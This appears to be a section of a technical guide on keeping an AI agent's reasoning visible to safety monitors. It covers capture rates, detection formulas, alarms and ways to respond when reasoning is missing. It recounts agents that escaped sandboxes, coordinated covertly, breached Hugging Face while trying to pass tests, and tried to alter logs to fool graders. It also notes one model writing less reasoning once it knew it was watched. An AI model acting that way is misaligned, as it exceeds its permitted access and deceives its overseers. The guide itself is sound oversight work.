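### What a lost explanation costs

To measure the capture rate, the team needs the model's own reasoning, because marker tests don't show how often a model reasons in each place. A reviewer, or a language model whose work a reviewer checks, finds the passages in the raw output that bear on a decision. A program then searches for those passages in the monitor's input.

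The capture rate affects how much misconduct the monitor detects. Let c be the share of harmful runs in which the decisive reasoning reaches the monitor. Let d1 be the share of harmful runs the monitor catches when it has that reasoning, and d0 the share it catches without it. Of all harmful runs, a fraction c × d1 are runs where the reasoning arrives and the monitor catches the misconduct. Another fraction, (1 − c) × d0, are runs where the reasoning is lost but the monitor catches the misconduct anyway, perhaps from the agent's actions. Adding them gives the overall detection rate:

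```
detection = c × d1 + (1 − c) × d0
```

With invented catch rates of 0.90 and 0.40, a capture rate of 0.95 gives:

```
0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.875
```

If the capture rate falls to 0.50, detection falls to 0.65, even though the model and the monitor haven't changed. The table compares this example with results calculated from METR's average catch rates for two agents and the same two invented capture rates.

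| Agent | d1 | d0 | Detection at c = 0.95 | Detection at c = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.875 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 at high effort | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The loss in detection depends on the gap between d1 and d0. METR's monitors received only summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning. For that model, the lower capture rate would reduce detection by about three percentage points.

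An average d0 can also be too optimistic for some kinds of misconduct. When GPT-5 served as METR's monitor, its failures tended to involve side tasks that the agent could mostly complete in its reasoning, so that it only had to write a number or a few words to a file. Without the reasoning, even a very capable monitor would have had little evidence to judge from. A team worried about similar misconduct should measure d0 on such tasks.

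To measure d1 and d0, the team can give the monitor the same harmful transcripts twice, once complete and once without the decisive reasoning. Both tests should use the same alarm threshold as in live operation. The formula assumes that the monitor receives either all of the reasoning or none of it, so the team should test partial losses separately. If a parser delivers only the harmless half of the agent's reasoning, the monitor may do worse than it would with an empty field.

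### Measure capture on harmful runs

The c in the formula has to come from harmful runs, which may be rare enough to have almost no effect on the average. Suppose an agent completes 9,900 ordinary runs with a capture rate of 99%, and 100 harmful runs with a capture rate of 50%:

```
(9,900 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.50) / 10,000 = 0.985
```

Using this average in the formula with the invented catch rates would give a detection rate of 0.89. The true rate is 0.65.

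Harmful runs could plausibly have a lower capture rate even if the model isn't hiding anything. The coding agent is more likely to skip the date test after a long session with many tool calls and failed attempts, and those conditions also expose parser faults. Models can also write differently when they misbehave. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote much less reasoning in the decoy test after learning of a monitor. Shorter reasoning would reduce d1 rather than c, because there is less text to capture, but it is another reason not to use ordinary runs to predict what a monitor will receive during a harmful one.

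A team can stage harmful runs by giving the agent a date test it can't fix, then checking the files to see whether it skipped the test. This identifies misconduct even when the reasoning is missing. If the decisive reasoning reaches the monitor in every one of 60 such runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that lose it is about 5%. The capture rate, c, would then be at least 0.95, and detection would be at least 0.875 with the invented catch rates. If the reasoning arrives in only 50 of 100 runs, c is plausibly between about 0.40 and 0.60, which puts detection between 0.60 and 0.70.

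In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, the UK AI Security Institute's Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor. The monitor missed under 1% or up to 23% of attacks, depending on how they had prepared the attacks.

### Whether published tests would reveal a parsing gap

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents two scores that sound similar to the capture rate. A language model rates chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether someone with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning. Coverage measures whether the reasoning contains every significant step the user would need to reach the model's answer.

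The grading instructions include a question in English about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. Complete reasoning in German scores 4 for coverage because it includes every step, but 0 for legibility because an English speaker can't be expected to read it. The sentence "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility because it is clear, but 2 for coverage because it omits how the model got 25.

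The researchers scored the models' reasoning only on hard problems that the models had answered correctly. They excluded easy problems because the text may have had nothing to do with how the model found the answer. They excluded wrong answers because these often come with confused reasoning, which would make the scores partly a measure of the model's ability. On tests such as AIME and GPQA, five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. Differences of a few points may come from the grader, since Qwen3 235B's legibility score fell from 97.3% to 93.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader.

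Coverage is a more promising measure for detecting parsing gaps than legibility, which would miss most of them. When the researchers deleted paragraphs from good chains of thought, the remaining text often stayed just as legible, but deleting reasoning lowered coverage substantially. One deletion replaced the whole chain of thought with an empty string, which is what a monitor receives when a parser puts all the reasoning in the answer field.

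But coverage reveals such a gap only if the grader reads the same text as the monitor. Emmons and colleagues scored the models' internal reasoning. A developer who does the same could report nearly perfect coverage while a faulty parser gives the production monitor nothing. If the developer scored each response twice, once from the raw reasoning and once from the monitor's input, a lower second score would show that text was lost before it reached the monitor. If both scores were low, the parser would probably not be the cause, and the model may have reasoned in its activations or written the missing steps somewhere else.

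Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish a legibility score of this kind, and report that Google DeepMind already does. Their recommendation on detection rates is more relevant to parsing, because they ask developers to disclose any material difference between the monitoring setup tested and the one used in production. For example, a developer might test the monitor on neatly separated reasoning from a research system but use a different parser in the product.

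The example program that Guan and colleagues published for OpenAI's evaluations has a similar limitation. It uses mocked outputs for both the model and the monitor, so running it as released doesn't test anyone's parser.

A team that runs the tests on its own agent could discover a severe parsing fault. If the reasoning field is always empty and the monitor never flags anything, the monitor's true positive rate is zero, and so is its score on the tests where researchers can verify the misconduct. A partial loss of reasoning would be harder to recognize, because the lower score could also mean that the model had become harder to monitor. Running the same monitor on reasoning taken directly from the raw output would show which of these had happened.

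The release also sets minimum sample sizes, which help with noisy scores but not with rare parser faults. OpenAI reports a score for verifiable misconduct if there are at least three positive cases. If a parser loses the reasoning in one run out of 20, there is only about a 14% chance that at least one of three cases will be missing its reasoning.

### Alarms for live use

A monitor that passed every test can later stop receiving reasoning when the model, the provider's interface or a software library changes, so the live system needs alarms for missing reasoning as well as for misconduct.

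| Alarm | What may have gone wrong | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning field is empty | A parser put the reasoning in another field | The request was simple, or thinking was off |
| The bill includes reasoning tokens, but there is no matching text | The software lost the text | The provider hides or summarizes the reasoning |
| The output contains an unknown tag | The model uses a format the parser doesn't recognize | The agent is writing code for a web page |
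| A tool argument contains deliberative language | The model is reasoning in commands or comments | The agent is copying text that someone else wrote |
| One of these rates changes after a software update | The update broke a parser or renamed a field | The agent started doing different work |

Empty reasoning fields are too common to investigate one by one, so the team should compare their frequency with the usual rate for the same model, settings and kind of task. If 12% of an agent's reasoning fields are normally empty and the figure jumps to 60% within an hour of an update, the update is probably the cause. This comparison can miss a fault that was there from the first day, because the usual rate would already include its effects. Marker tests before launch help rule out such a fault.

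Token counts can show that a field shouldn't be empty. At about four characters per token, a bill for 2,000 reasoning tokens should come with roughly 8,000 characters of text. Summaries will always be shorter than this, so when a provider returns them, only a complete absence of text suggests a problem, and only if the developer requested summaries. With an open-weight model, the reasoning token count may also be wrong when the parser fails, as vLLM's is when the opening tag is missing. Comparing total output tokens with the text in all the fields avoids this problem.

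Searching tool arguments for words such as "wait" and "actually" is the least reliable way to detect missed reasoning. A low count doesn't show that reasoning is absent, since Qwen3-8B's no-think answers could contain reasoning with hardly any such words. The search is more useful for choosing a few transcripts for a person to read.

Software updates are the easiest problem to prepare for, because the team can rerun the replays and marker tests before an update goes live. It can also keep sending marked test runs through the live system, perhaps once an hour, and raise an alarm if a marker doesn't reach the monitor. OpenAI is adding similar automated probes to its research systems to check regularly that security controls work.

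### Runs that no monitor reads

None of these alarms will go off if the monitor isn't connected to the run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a serious case from July 2026, when the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but they found flaws in a service that supplied software packages. They used the service to get online and to leave messages for one another. While looking for ways to pass the test, they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

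The agents left plenty of evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board within a week. Some recognized in their reasoning that they were going too far, including one that described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized".

OpenAI already monitored reasoning in many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

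That claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it was made in hindsight. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognize these kinds of behavior. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also questions whether a monitor could pick out the relevant reasoning from millions of transcripts precisely enough for staff to act on it. It points out that OpenAI's first usable warning came from data about its infrastructure, not from the agents' reasoning.

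The detection formula needs another term to account for such runs. If m is the share of harmful runs that any monitor reads, then:

```
detection = m × (c × d1 + (1 − c) × d0)
```

With the earlier invented figures and a capture rate of 0.95, monitoring only 80% of harmful runs would reduce detection from 0.875 to 0.70. In the evaluations behind the incident, m was zero for the reasoning monitors, so a perfect parser would have made no difference.

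Monitoring only a random sample of runs, or only the runs that seem risky in advance, could also miss the ones that matter. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this evaluation. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Someone planning the monitoring might have worried more about the tasks that the models could do.

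The team can find unread runs by comparing the runs its systems started with the runs the monitor scored. The list of started runs has to come from the software that launches them, since the monitor's log can't include a run it never received. It is safer to prevent a run from starting without a monitor. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all work with tools, and OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards until it complied.

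The records also have to be stored where agents can't change them, because comparing an agent's raw output with the monitor's input isn't reliable if the agent can edit that output. Some agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to make a grader believe they hadn't cheated. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

### Responding to missing reasoning

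Missing reasoning is usually weak evidence of misconduct, because many harmless settings and software faults can cause it. The right response depends mainly on what the agent is about to do.

| Response | Cost | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed and record the gap | Almost none | Reading files, searching, or edits that are easy to undo | Any harm happens before anyone looks |
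| Have a monitor read the whole transcript | More computing and a short delay | Most changes to code or documents | The explanation may not be anywhere in the transcript |
| Hold the action | The agent stops working | Deleting data, sending money, changing access rights | Someone or something still has to decide |
| Ask a person | Staff time and a longer delay | Serious or irreversible actions that remain unclear | The person may have the same incomplete record |

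An operator can combine these responses, for example by holding an action while a monitor reads the transcript, then asking a person only if the result is unclear. A check is worth its cost when:

```
chance the action is harmful × chance the check catches it × loss if it goes ahead > cost of the check
```

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 actions with missing reasoning is harmful. Reading the whole transcript costs $0.10 per action and catches half of the harmful ones, so it is worthwhile if a harmful action would cost more than $200. Asking a person costs $20 per action and catches 80%, so it is worthwhile above $25,000. If the person sees only actions that passed the transcript check, that check has already caught about half of the harmful ones, and the threshold rises to about $50,000. An operator would have to estimate its own figures, but these show why it can make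 sense to read the transcript when the coding agent edits a test, and to call a person when it is about to delete a customer database.

The number of cases also limits how often an operator can ask for human review. If an agent makes 100,000 tool calls a day and 12% have an empty reasoning field, reviewing each empty field for two minutes would take 400 staff hours a day. Reviewers with that workload would probably start approving everything. Reserving human review for high-stakes actions keeps the workload manageable.

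OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This suggests that reviewing an action before it runs can prevent a good deal of harm even if the reasoning monitor isn't working, at least when the action looks dangerous. It would be less useful against a subtle change to a test.

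OpenAI now pages staff at any hour when its reasoning monitors raise a severe alert. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity, even if the evidence of a problem is incomplete. An agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour, so irreversible actions still need to be held before they run. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

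The incident also shows why the team should agree on such a rule beforehand. On June 27, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

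When a reasoning field is empty, the team should look for the reasoning in the raw output of the original call. Running the step again produces reasoning that explains only the new attempt. If the agent skipped the date test the first time and repairs it the second time, the operator still doesn't know why it skipped the test. If the original reasoning is in the raw output, the software lost it, and the team should add that output to the replay set so that the next update can't bring the fault back unnoticed. If it isn't there, changing the parser won't help, and the team should use d0 when estimating how much misconduct the monitor would catch in similar runs.
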